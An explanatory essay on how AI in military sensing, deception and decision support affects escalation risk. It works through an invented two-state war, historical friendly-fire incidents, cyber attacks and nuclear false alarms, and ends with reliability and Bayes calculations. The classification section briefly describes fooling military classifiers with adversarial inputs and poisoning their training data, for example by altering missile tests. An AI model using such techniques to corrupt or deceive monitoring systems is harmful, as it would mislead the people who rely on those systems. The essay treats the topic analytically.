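# How AI-enabled sensing and deception affect escalation risk in nuclear, conventional and cyber conflict

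## What sensing, deception and escalation mean

Military sensing means finding out where an opponent's forces are and what they are doing, using satellite images, radar, underwater sound, intercepted radio traffic and human reports. Military deception means giving the opponent a false picture of one's own forces by hiding them, building decoys or feeding false data into the opponent's systems. Armed forces have always done both, and they now use artificial intelligence for both. They chiefly use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes the United States, China and Russia as racing to put AI into their conventional forces and into nuclear command and control. Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures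 through which leaders learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces.

A side that misreads the situation could turn a small war into a large one. Whether AI makes that more likely depends a good deal on the learning margin, the number of mistakes a side can make, notice and correct before one of them decides the outcome. A navy that mistakes a decoy for a destroyer wastes a missile and learns from the error, but a government that mistakes a sensor fault for a nuclear attack may not get another chance.

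### Escalation and its three forms

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers important. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, uses much the same definition and stresses how much escalation therefore depends on perception. A tenth day of shelling along the same front is usually not escalation, however bloody, while one bomb on a capital that both sides had spared probably is. An opponent can easily miss a line that depends on the other side's perception. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, and China sent in its army after US leaders had discounted the chance that it would intervene.

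In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, Chernavskikh and Palayer sort escalation by intention, as most of the literature does. Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours, Arvia and Belmar, are fighting over an island and have so far not attacked each other's mainland.

Arvia starts to lose, and its president orders the bombing of a mainland port to force a ceasefire. This is deliberate escalation, because Arvia knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage.

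In another version of the war, Arvia bombs a radar station because it guides Belmar's anti-aircraft missiles. Arvia does not know that Belmar also uses the radar to detect nuclear missiles. Strategists call such sharing between nuclear and conventional forces entanglement. Belmar's leaders conclude that Arvia is blinding them before a nuclear attack. The escalation is inadvertent because Arvia meant to hit the radar but did not foresee how Belmar would interpret the strike.

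Or an Arvian drone, under orders to spare civilian shipping, misidentifies a passenger ferry as a troop ship and sinks it. This is accidental escalation, which results from a mistaken act or an unauthorised one, such as a missile crew firing without permission.

Real cases can be harder to classify. Johnson gives the example of a third party that hacks a state's nuclear command system under a false flag. The victim mistakes the intrusion for the start of a rival's first strike and responds to the rival. Johnson calls this catalytic escalation. A nuclear launch in response to a false alarm is equally hard to classify, because the order is deliberate but the reason for it is a mistake. Sensing errors and successful deceptions tend to produce deliberate acts based on mistakes.

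One objection, from the MIT Center for International Studies, is that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair caution against saying too readily that countries stumble into war. But a leader who is misled by false information may still authorise a strike, and counting authorisations would class the resulting war as intended. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) also defines escalation risk as both the probability and the consequence of an enemy responding with more intense force, or with new capabilities, targets or domains. Even a small probability therefore deserves attention when the consequence is nuclear.

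### Why nuclear deterrence depends on hidden forces

Nuclear deterrence keeps a state from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation that it could not bear. The threat is only as credible as the forces that would survive an attack to carry it out. Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy call this capability the central pillar of deterrence.

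Counterforce means attacks aimed at an opponent's weapons and command systems, especially its nuclear ones. Its most ambitious form is the disarming first strike, which is meant to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. Lalwani names two other ways to prevent a second strike: disabling the networks through which leaders would order retaliation, and building missile defences good enough to stop the missiles that survive a first strike.

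Countries protect some nuclear weapons by hardening them and others by hiding them. A missile silo cannot move, so its builders harden it against blast. A ballistic-missile submarine survives by staying undetected, and a mobile launcher, a large vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile, survives by moving between hiding places. Countries mix these methods differently, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. The United States spreads its weapons over silos, submarines and bombers, Britain has only submarines, and Russia and China also use mobile launchers. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who finds all but one submarine has probably failed.

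Each side is therefore safer when it cannot find the other's weapons, even though openness eases tension in most disputes. Only the weapons' location has to stay secret, because they cannot deter an opponent who doesn't know they exist.

Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that stability removes the pressure to strike early, but a state may still choose war over its core interests. Suppose Belmar comes to believe that Arvia's satellites can track all of its launchers. In a crisis, Belmar's generals then have a reason to fire their missiles before they lose them, and Arvia, expecting this, has a reason to strike even earlier. According to SIPRI, AI may both frighten the state whose forces are exposed and embolden the state that thinks it can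 hit them. Belmar's fear, or Arvia's mistaken confidence that it has found every launcher, is enough to create pressure to strike first even if the satellites don't work.

A government that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive an attack can adopt launch on warning, a posture that allows it to order nuclear retaliation on the basis of sensor data, before the incoming warheads land. It then relies on detecting an attack rather than on hiding its weapons, and it has little time to respond. Lalwani puts the flight time at less than thirty minutes for most land-based missiles between the United States and Russia or China. The time is shorter still between neighbours such as India and Pakistan.

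SIPRI names Russia and the United States as states with a launch-on-warning posture. The United States has the option to launch on warning, but the Council on Foreign Relations points out that nothing requires a president to use it and that American forces can withstand an initial attack. China's position is less settled. In June 2025 the SIPRI paper grouped China with India as states that typically store warheads apart from deployed launchers in peacetime and so would be slower to fire. By November, Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, judged that China had every element of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture in place, including alerted nuclear forces and systems that can detect, characterise and track an incoming strike.

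### One observation, from sensor to decision

Hunting for hidden forces and watching for an attack involve the same six steps: collect, combine, classify, report, decide and act. Suppose an Arvian satellite photographs a forest in Belmar, and the image shows a long dark shape on a logging road.

At the collection step, AI can help Arvia direct drones and satellites to watch more ground for longer. Belmar can interfere before any software processes an image. Lalwani lists mostly low-tech methods, including netting, bridges, tunnels, and short moves at night or under heavy cloud. In a war, Belmar might also attack the satellites.

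Arvia's analysts then combine the photograph with other material, perhaps an intercepted radio call and last week's drone footage of the same road. AI has a clear advantage here because satellites, aircraft and intercepts already produce more data than human analysts can process, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. The hiding side can respond by making its false evidence consistent, for instance by sending radio traffic from the location of a dummy vehicle.

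The next step is classification. The shape could be a missile launcher, a timber lorry or a decoy. A machine-learning classifier compares it with the examples in its training data and returns a label with a score, such as "launcher, 91 per cent". Belmar can mislead the classifier by building better decoys or by using an adversarial input, which is an object, image or signal designed to make the software misclassify it. It can also use data poisoning, which means corrupting the data from which Arvia's system learns, possibly years before the crisis. Winter-Levy suggests that a state could do this by altering its missile tests when it expects an opponent to be watching. The 91 per cent score is based on how the shape compares with past examples, so the true odds may be quite different if Belmar has since changed its lorries or studied the classifier.

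The label then goes up the chain of command as a report. Armed forces have procedures for this step. For missile warning, Hayes (2026) summarises a US Strategic Command instruction that covers the command hierarchy and how to avoid and manage errors. AI can draft and route reports faster, but an intruder in the network can delay or alter them. Even without an intruder, a report can lose its caveats on the way, so that "launcher, 91 per cent" reaches the top as "launcher located".

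At the decision step, a commander or head of state weighs the report against everything else, possibly with a decision-support system (software that organises information, predicts events or recommends actions). The standard of proof can be lower than an outsider would guess. According to War on the Rocks, launching under attack becomes an option for the United States when early-warning data indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence".

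If Arvia strikes, its weapon takes time to arrive. Horowitz notes that a launcher will have moved from its last known position by then, so Arvia has to keep repeating the earlier steps on the same vehicle while the weapon is on its way. Each repetition gives Belmar another chance to interfere.

In early warning, a state that fears attack looks for the heat of a rocket motor and cannot wait for the satellite's next pass. The classifier also has less to learn from, because no large record of nuclear attacks exists, so developers would have to train it on simulated data. Horowitz adds that an adversary or a third party might hack or spoof it.

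### The uses of AI that matter here

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that AI is closer to electricity than to a weapon, and therefore doubts that "military AI" has any single effect on deterrence. Four uses of AI are relevant to sensing and deception. Early warning detects and reports missile attacks. Surveillance and targeting find forces and guide weapons to them. Decision support presents a situation, forecasts an opponent's actions or recommends a response. Cyber operations break into or defend the systems that the other three rely on.

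The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than sixty specialists, lists eight ways AI can enter nuclear systems, from weapons research and maintenance to directing forces. The participants thought these uses differed widely in risk, with research among the safest and decision support among the most dangerous.

Most of the relevant software is outside nuclear weapon systems. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said that they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons (Horowitz 2026). Those promises do not cover the drones, satellites and planning tools used in conventional war, which supply much of what a leader believes when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Conventional systems can also change nuclear policy. Russia's revised 2024 doctrine explicitly includes attacks by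 uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI links the change to drone incursions during the war in Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces have used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar.

Informed people disagree about how AI will affect escalation. Some expect it to expose hidden forces and speed up war. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists what a successful attacker would have to do simultaneously, including suppressing launch on warning and destroying every submarine within minutes, and treats a large lead in AI as a danger to deterrence. Faster fighting would also remove the delay that, according to one panellist at the Federation of American Scientists meeting, gives diplomacy time to work. Others expect AI to help the hider more and to make attackers cautious. Edward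 Geist, whom Lonergan cites against the enthusiasts, thinks AI may act as a "fog of war machine". Horowitz gives further reasons for calm: militaries want systems that work, leaders dislike limiting their own options, and recognising a launch sooner could leave more time to think. Horowitz also thinks it is too early for evidence to settle the dispute. Much of it depends on how sure an attacker would need to be, since even one that found nineteen launchers out of twenty could still be fired on by the last.

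## Step one: decide how recoverable an error would be

An assessment starts from one specific mistake that a sensor, a decoy or software could cause, such as taking an airliner for a bomber. Error recoverability is how far people can undo or contain the effects of that mistake once they discover it. Four questions help to estimate it and also give a rough idea of the learning margin. Can anyone undo the effects? Does the truth emerge before the other side must respond? How many real trials does a force get against this opponent? Does anyone find out that an error occurred?

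A real trial uses the system against the actual opponent in actual conditions, not in an exercise. Good answers to some of the questions do not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, an air-defence crew could fire a thousand times and learn nothing if nobody told it which targets were decoys.

| Question | Nuclear conflict | Conventional conflict | Cyber conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the effects? | Not once a warhead has detonated | Deaths are permanent, but a force can usually absorb the loss and carry on | Often, within hours or days, though destroyed data may be gone for good |
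| Does the truth emerge before the other side must respond? | Often not, since leaders may have less than thirty minutes | Usually, since governments tend to have hours or days | The victim can usually wait, though naming the attacker may take months |
| How many real trials does a force get? | None of a full attack, many of routine handling | Dozens to thousands in a long war, few in a short one | Many against ordinary networks, few against one well-defended system |
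| Does anyone find out about the error? | Sometimes, but secrecy hides near misses | Usually, from wreckage or casualties | Not always, since intruders hide and victims may keep quiet |

These are answers for a typical mistake, and every column has exceptions.

### Conventional war: the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Deaths from a mistaken strike are irreversible, but an army rarely loses a war because of one mistake. It can change its procedures and try again, as both sides have done many times in Ukraine. It usually finds out when a missile has hit the wrong thing, because the strike leaves wreckage. Missed targets are harder to notice. A commander whose drones fly past a camouflaged gun may not know the gun is there until it fires.

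The coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 used the Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, to protect its troops from ballistic missiles. On 22 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, according to FlightGlobal (2004).

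The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated. Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. Coalition aircraft were supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio query, but the system for this, Mode IV, performed very poorly. The Board was not surprised, because Mode IV had performed poorly in many training exercises. Batteries also had weak links to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters, so a crew could not easily check what it saw against what others saw.

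The software ran largely on automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust it. That suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries faced only nine threatening Iraqi missiles in thirty days, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had also become less skilled at keeping track of aircraft because twelve years of training had focused on ballistic missiles. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing rules. If the crew did follow the rules, discipline would not have saved the aircraft, because the rules allowed the mistake.

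Commanders quickly learned that they had lost friendly aircraft, and they did not have to explain the loss to an opponent. If a neutral country had lost an aircraft this way, there would probably have been days to explain what happened.

The Board recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control through new software, displays and training. The US armed forces eventually replaced Mode IV with a newer standard, Mode 5. The Board also expected Patriot to develop by about 2015 into a better-connected system called MEADS, but the United States decided in 2011 not to buy it. The Army had ample opportunity to learn from its errors but did so slowly. Exercises had exposed the identification problem before the war, and the second shoot-down came eleven days after the first. The Board was puzzled that the problem had never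 attracted enough support for a proper repair.

### Nuclear-armed rivals: the stray missile of 2022

No one can reverse a nuclear detonation, warning time is short, and there have been almost no real trials. An attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike on the actual opponent, and no early-warning crew has ever seen a real nuclear attack. The closest things to trials are accidents and false alarms, which governments have good reason to keep secret.

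On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile from Sirsa, in the north of the country. It flew about 200 kilometres and came down near Mian Channu in Pakistan (Kadidal and Gairola, *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan*). A flight of that length takes minutes, but India did not acknowledge the launch until 11 March, when it blamed a "technical malfunction" and called the incident "deeply regrettable" (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). Pakistan therefore had to choose its response long before India explained the launch publicly. It did not fire back. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) notes that the missile had hit neither civilians nor a military target.

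The first official account was wrong, or at least badly incomplete, and correcting it took more than five months. In August an Indian court of inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed them, Kadidal (2022) reported. The air force later told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had "remained connected to the junction box" and that the convoy commander had failed to have them disconnected before the launcher moved, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*.

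Not everyone has accepted the correction. The Pakistani analyst Kazmi rules out an accident and thinks India most likely targeted Pakistan deliberately. To an outsider, the Indian account seems better supported because it names a specific fault and embarrassed the air force that gave it, although one of the dismissed officers is contesting the blame in court. But a Pakistani general who shared Kazmi's view would plan for the next missile on the assumption that the last one was deliberate.

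The Indian government told the same court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. It was defending a dismissal, so it had a motive to stress the danger, but the claim is plausible. The mistake was recoverable because a single missile with no warhead landed harmlessly in peacetime. A Pakistani official described the BrahMos as nuclear-capable, and nobody can tell from a radar track what a missile is carrying. If a missile had gone astray in May 2025, when the two countries were exchanging missile strikes, Pakistani commanders would have had little reason to treat one more BrahMos as an accident.

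### Cyber conflict: the spread of NotPetya in 2017

A defender who finds an intruder in a network can revoke the stolen passwords, patch the software and remove the malware, as Lawfare explains. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer studied five major cyber operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017 that investigators have attributed to Russian-sponsored groups. Ukrainian staff restored the election commission's computers within 20 hours. They restored power within six hours after a 2015 cut, by switching to manual control, and within 75 minutes after a 2016 cut.

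The attackers took 19 months to prepare the first power cut and 31 months to prepare the second. An intruder can practise on ordinary networks every day but gets few attempts at a particular power grid, and each one takes a long time. Discovery does not reliably stop an attack. The companies that lost power in 2015 had all noticed the intrusion months earlier, but none reported it or acted on it.

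NotPetya was much harder to undo. It entered Ukrainian companies on 27 June 2017 through an update to a popular accounting program, then copied itself across their networks and those of foreign firms that did business in Ukraine. It demanded a ransom, but the contact address did not work and victims who paid could not recover their data. The shipping company Maersk had trouble loading and unloading at 76 ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost systems for surgery, radiology and cardiology for about a week and administrative systems for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). The department announced those charges against Russian military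 intelligence officers more than three years after the attack.

Tom Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, argues that people exaggerate the danger of such spillover. He puts the worldwide damage at about $10 billion and says that economies absorbed it easily and that victims outside the Russia–Ukraine conflict made no meaningful visible response. Russia also hurt itself, since the malware reached its oil company Rosneft and its largest bank, Sberbank. These figures are rough, because Johansmeyer can trace only $4.9 billion to particular victims and his $245 million estimate for Russia rests on a fraction he admits is arbitrary.

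The lack of retaliation is better evidence, but it has more than one explanation. The British and American governments did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018, nearly eight months later, by which time most of the affected companies were working again. They might have reacted differently to a hospital failure that killed many patients. Nothing forced them to respond before they knew who was responsible.

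The attackers also got to try again later in 2017 with a related operation, BadRabbit, which spread in a much more controlled way. NotPetya may have taught them caution, or they may just have wanted something different. If they did learn control, it made their operation less effective. Maschmeyer rates BadRabbit's strategic value as negligible and NotPetya as the only one of the five operations with a measurable effect on the balance of power.

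### Can an organisation learn without making the mistake?

Some organisations cannot rely on trial and error, because a serious error could leave them no chance to try again. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, describes several of them. La Porte and Consolini belonged to a Berkeley group that studied air traffic control, electricity supply and US Navy aircraft carriers, all of which had far fewer disasters than existing theory predicted. The group called them high-reliability organisations. They train constantly, keep backups for people as well as equipment, and encourage staff to report small mistakes. When the pace rises, authority moves from the highest-ranking person to whoever knows most about the problem, so even a junior sailor can stop a landing that looks unsafe.

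A carrier crew handles thousands of ordinary landings, and each gives it a chance to catch a small error before it grows. Crews that maintain missiles have similar chances, but a president deciding whether a warning is real does not. A narrow learning margin therefore matters more for the president's decision than for the crews' work.

Sagan, in *The limits of safety* (1993), tested the theory against the history of American nuclear forces and found many near misses previously unknown to outsiders. In the related abstract *Limits of safety*, Sagan blames three conditions. Nuclear organisations are so complex that adding a safety device often creates a hidden way for several devices to fail together. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly causes others. And their members have their own interests to protect, which limits what they learn from accidents and near-accidents. The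 publisher's description of the book lists incomprehension, political manoeuvring and cover-ups among the obstacles to learning.

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection of essays, describes a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis. A bear set off an intruder alarm at a base in Minnesota, and the wrong alarm then sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, signalling the start of a war. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed fighters took off.

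A believer in high reliability could say that the last safeguard worked. Sagan could reply that the alarm, itself a safety device, caused the danger and that its fault had gone unnoticed until a crisis. The event fits both readings, but a force that adopts the first, more comforting reading has little reason to change anything. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) place Sagan and La Porte in opposing schools and are dissatisfied with both. Sagan judged the military more generously than his argument might suggest, concluding that it did worse than people knew at the time but better than anyone should have expected. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces this closing passage.

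Governments might still learn from each other over decades. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, looked for changes in what the two superpowers believed about nuclear weapons and found different degrees of learning in five areas: destructive power, control problems, the spread of nuclear weapons, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of deterrent forces. The superpowers learned a good deal about control, fitting coded locks to weapons and setting up a hotline between their leaders, but much less about restraining the arms race. Some of the learning came from watching the other side. Nye records in a note that the US Air Force decided that keeping rail-mobile missiles in garrisons might be safe enough after it saw the Soviet Union do so.

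The number of accidents involving American nuclear weapons fell from nineteen in the 1950s to twelve in the 1960s and one between 1970 and 1980. This is real progress, but it came in the daily handling of weapons, which provides more trials than any other part of nuclear work. Crises provide few trials, and governments can draw dangerous lessons from them. After fighting Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, Indian officials concluded that a limited war was possible between nuclear-armed states, but even if several such wars stayed limited, a later one might not.

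### How many clean trials would be enough

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure (2,995 by the exact formula). If one trial fails, the tester needs roughly 4,700 in total.

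Armed forces seldom come close to such numbers. In 2003 Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. Even if all nine succeeded, by the exact formula, the true failure rate could be as high as 28 per cent. The risk to friendly aircraft was far smaller, with two shoot-downs in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. To show before the war that the risk was no higher than that, the Army would have needed around 60,000 test flights without a shoot-down, more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign.

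The Ukrainian defenders' three quick recoveries are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent. Defenders of ordinary office networks can estimate their failure rate more precisely because they face enough attacks to reach 3,000 trials, but their record is weak evidence of how a power grid would cope.

For a disarming strike, *n* is zero and the formula gives no reassurance. Counting years instead puts the upper bound at nearly 4 per cent a year, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the first Soviet test in 1949. A risk that high would be alarming, and the calculation cannot exclude it. The calculation also treats 1962 and 1995 as equally dangerous, which they surely weren't. Scouras, in *Reflections*, considers case studies, expert judgement, probabilistic risk assessment and complex systems theory as ways to estimate the likelihood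 that deterrence fails, and concludes that none is sufficient alone.

The assumption that trials are independent is hard to satisfy. Three thousand photographs of the same ten launchers are closer to ten independent trials than to 3,000. An opponent who changes its camouflage also reduces the value of every earlier trial.

Developers can simulate as many trials as they like, but a simulator tests a system only against what the simulator's designers included. Suppose that Arvia's classifier sorts a million simulated launchers and decoys without an error, which puts the bound on its error rate at three in a million. If 5 per cent of the objects it is shown in Belmar are decoys of a type missing from the simulator, and it misclassifies all of them, its real error rate is 5 per cent, more than 16,000 times the bound. A failure in simulation can still expose a real flaw, so simulations are better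 at finding faults than at proving that none remain.

The computer scientist David Parnas raised this problem in the 1980s, after resigning from an advisory panel on President Reagan's planned missile defence. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* revisits his argument that the software would have to work the first time, against decoys whose characteristics nobody knew and which the enemy could change on the day of an attack. Military programmers normally repair software in the field, but a missile battle lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. Machine learning makes the shortage of real cases more serious, because the system needs them for training as well as testing. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, warns that a system trained on other crises could miss or misread the signals of a nuclear one. Training on simulations and wargames instead may introduce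 other errors, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

### When the target matters more than the kind of conflict

The table's columns sort mistakes by kind of conflict, which can mislead. A conventional bomb that destroys an ammunition depot leaves the depot's owner time to investigate. If the same bomb hit Belmar's dual-use radar, Belmar's leaders might have only minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack had begun. Because the error could end in a nuclear launch, the strike has the narrow learning margin of nuclear conflict, even though Arvia used a conventional weapon. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives examples of systems where an opponent could misread a conventional attack this way, including satellites, communications networks, and missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

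Intrusions carry the same danger, and malware can reach such a system without anyone choosing it as a target. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, went on to infect more than 100,000 computers elsewhere, according to War on the Rocks. It did little damage there because its designers had made it act only on particular equipment. An engineer who found unfamiliar code in a missile-warning network during a crisis could not safely assume it was similarly limited, and might need weeks to work out its purpose even if removing it took only an hour.

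An analyst should therefore answer the four questions for the intended target, for the most dangerous system that a mistake could plausibly reach, and for what the opponent might reasonably believe about that system. Some errors within a nuclear force are also easy to correct. For example, if software orders the wrong spare part for a ballistic-missile submarine, the crew can usually send it back.

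Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukrainian drones struck its bomber bases and radars, so strikes on nuclear-related targets do not always lead to disaster. But ten such strikes without a nuclear response would still be consistent with a risk of about one in four per strike.

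## Step two: work out what a warning is worth

A leader who receives a warning of nuclear attack may have to respond before anyone can confirm it. How much to believe the warning depends partly on the equipment that produced it and partly on how likely an attack was just before the alarm, which is easier to forget.

### How missile warning works

A ballistic missile's motor burns for the first few minutes of flight, and infrared satellites can detect the heat almost anywhere on Earth. Some minutes later the missile rises above the horizon of a ground radar, which tracks it as a solid object. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater, who were investigating a run of false alarms, call this pairing of satellites and radar a fundamental feature of the American system.

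This principle is called dual phenomenology. It works because an event that sets off one kind of sensor by mistake is unlikely to set off the other. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket motor in infrared, but it produces no radar echo along a missile's path. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An infrared satellite would not have confirmed that report, because the Moon has no hot exhaust.

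According to the Archive, satellites give 25 to 30 minutes of warning, and the radars that watch for intercontinental missiles give about 15. A leader who waits for both sensors loses nearly half the available time, and a larger share if the missiles come from a submarine close to shore.

Engineers also have to decide how sensitive to make the satellites. If they filter out everything that merely resembles a launch, they may filter out a real one. The American system therefore produced a steady flow of detections for people to sort. In 1979 its command posts held 1,544 routine conferences on harmless detections and sensor adjustments, and 78 more on possible threats to North America. If a threat still seemed possible, officers called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders and allowed precautions such as launching airborne command posts. The last level, a missile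 attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by the time Hart and Goldwater reported.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, showed a mass Soviet attack. Software for simulating an attack had got into the live display, and nobody could later reproduce the failure. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected none. Officers noticed such contradictions within about a minute and judged the attack false in less than six. A brief Air Force history page,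 *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes.

Accounts also differ on how far the alert spread. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, while PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that some officers were sceptical from the start because tensions were low.

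The alarms of 1980 came from a faulty computer chip that cost less than fifty cents. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. On 28 May the screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds.

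*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the longer alarm of 3 June from declassified documents. At about 2.25 a.m. the same screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes bomber crews had orders to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD gave an all-clear at 2.28 and assessed the data as false at 2.40. At 2.49 the duty officer at the Pentagon nevertheless called a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alarm ended after 33 minutes. It recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. The crews started their engines again, and Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

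Officers told the Senate investigators they had become convinced the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had corrected the machine's error and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Podvig is less reassured, because the officers could see direct sensor data showing no attack and still gave weight to a display of random numbers. The evidence that finally ended the alarm was available almost from the beginning, which supports Podvig's criticism.

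Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensor. They infer this from the positions of the sun, the satellite and the base.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, the warning was also suspiciously clear, having passed 28 or 29 checks, and other operators had registered no missiles. Under the rules, he should have relied on the computer's readings. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. He was certain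 only after 23 minutes, when no missiles had landed. Several higher command posts would have had to accept the alarm before anyone could order a launch, so popular accounts that Petrov saved the world may overstate his role.

The alarm of 25 January 1995 began with a real rocket, which American and Norwegian scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice, but the Nuclear Museum thinks a bureaucratic error kept the message from Russian officials and radar crews. On radar the rocket resembled an American submarine-launched Trident II missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The crews tracked it until they saw it was not heading for Russia. Estimates of how long this took range from a few minutes to half an hour.

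President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and a former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig told Russia Matters, in *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin and that officials may have staged the briefcase scene the next day. He also said that standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear detonations on Russian soil. Podvig's less dramatic account seems more likely, though Russian officials had reasons both to exaggerate the incident and to play it down.

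Petrov's rule about small attacks would have helped less in 1995. The Russian military was then studying the possibility that a single missile, exploding at high altitude, could blind its radars before the main attack. One missile could therefore plausibly have been the start of an attack, and the crews needed its trajectory to rule that out.

### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack once an alarm has sounded. It combines the prior, meaning the chance of an attack before the alarm, with how often the system sounds when there is an attack and when there isn't:

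P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

The following numbers are invented. Belmar's warning system catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of every 100,000, or about once in eleven years. In calm times, the prior chance that Arvia attacks in any given hour is 1 in 10 million. Over 10 billion such hours, Arvia would attack in about 1,000, and the system would detect about 990 of those attacks. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms. About 990 of the roughly 101,000 alarms would be real, so the chance that a given alarm signals an attack is about 1 per cent.

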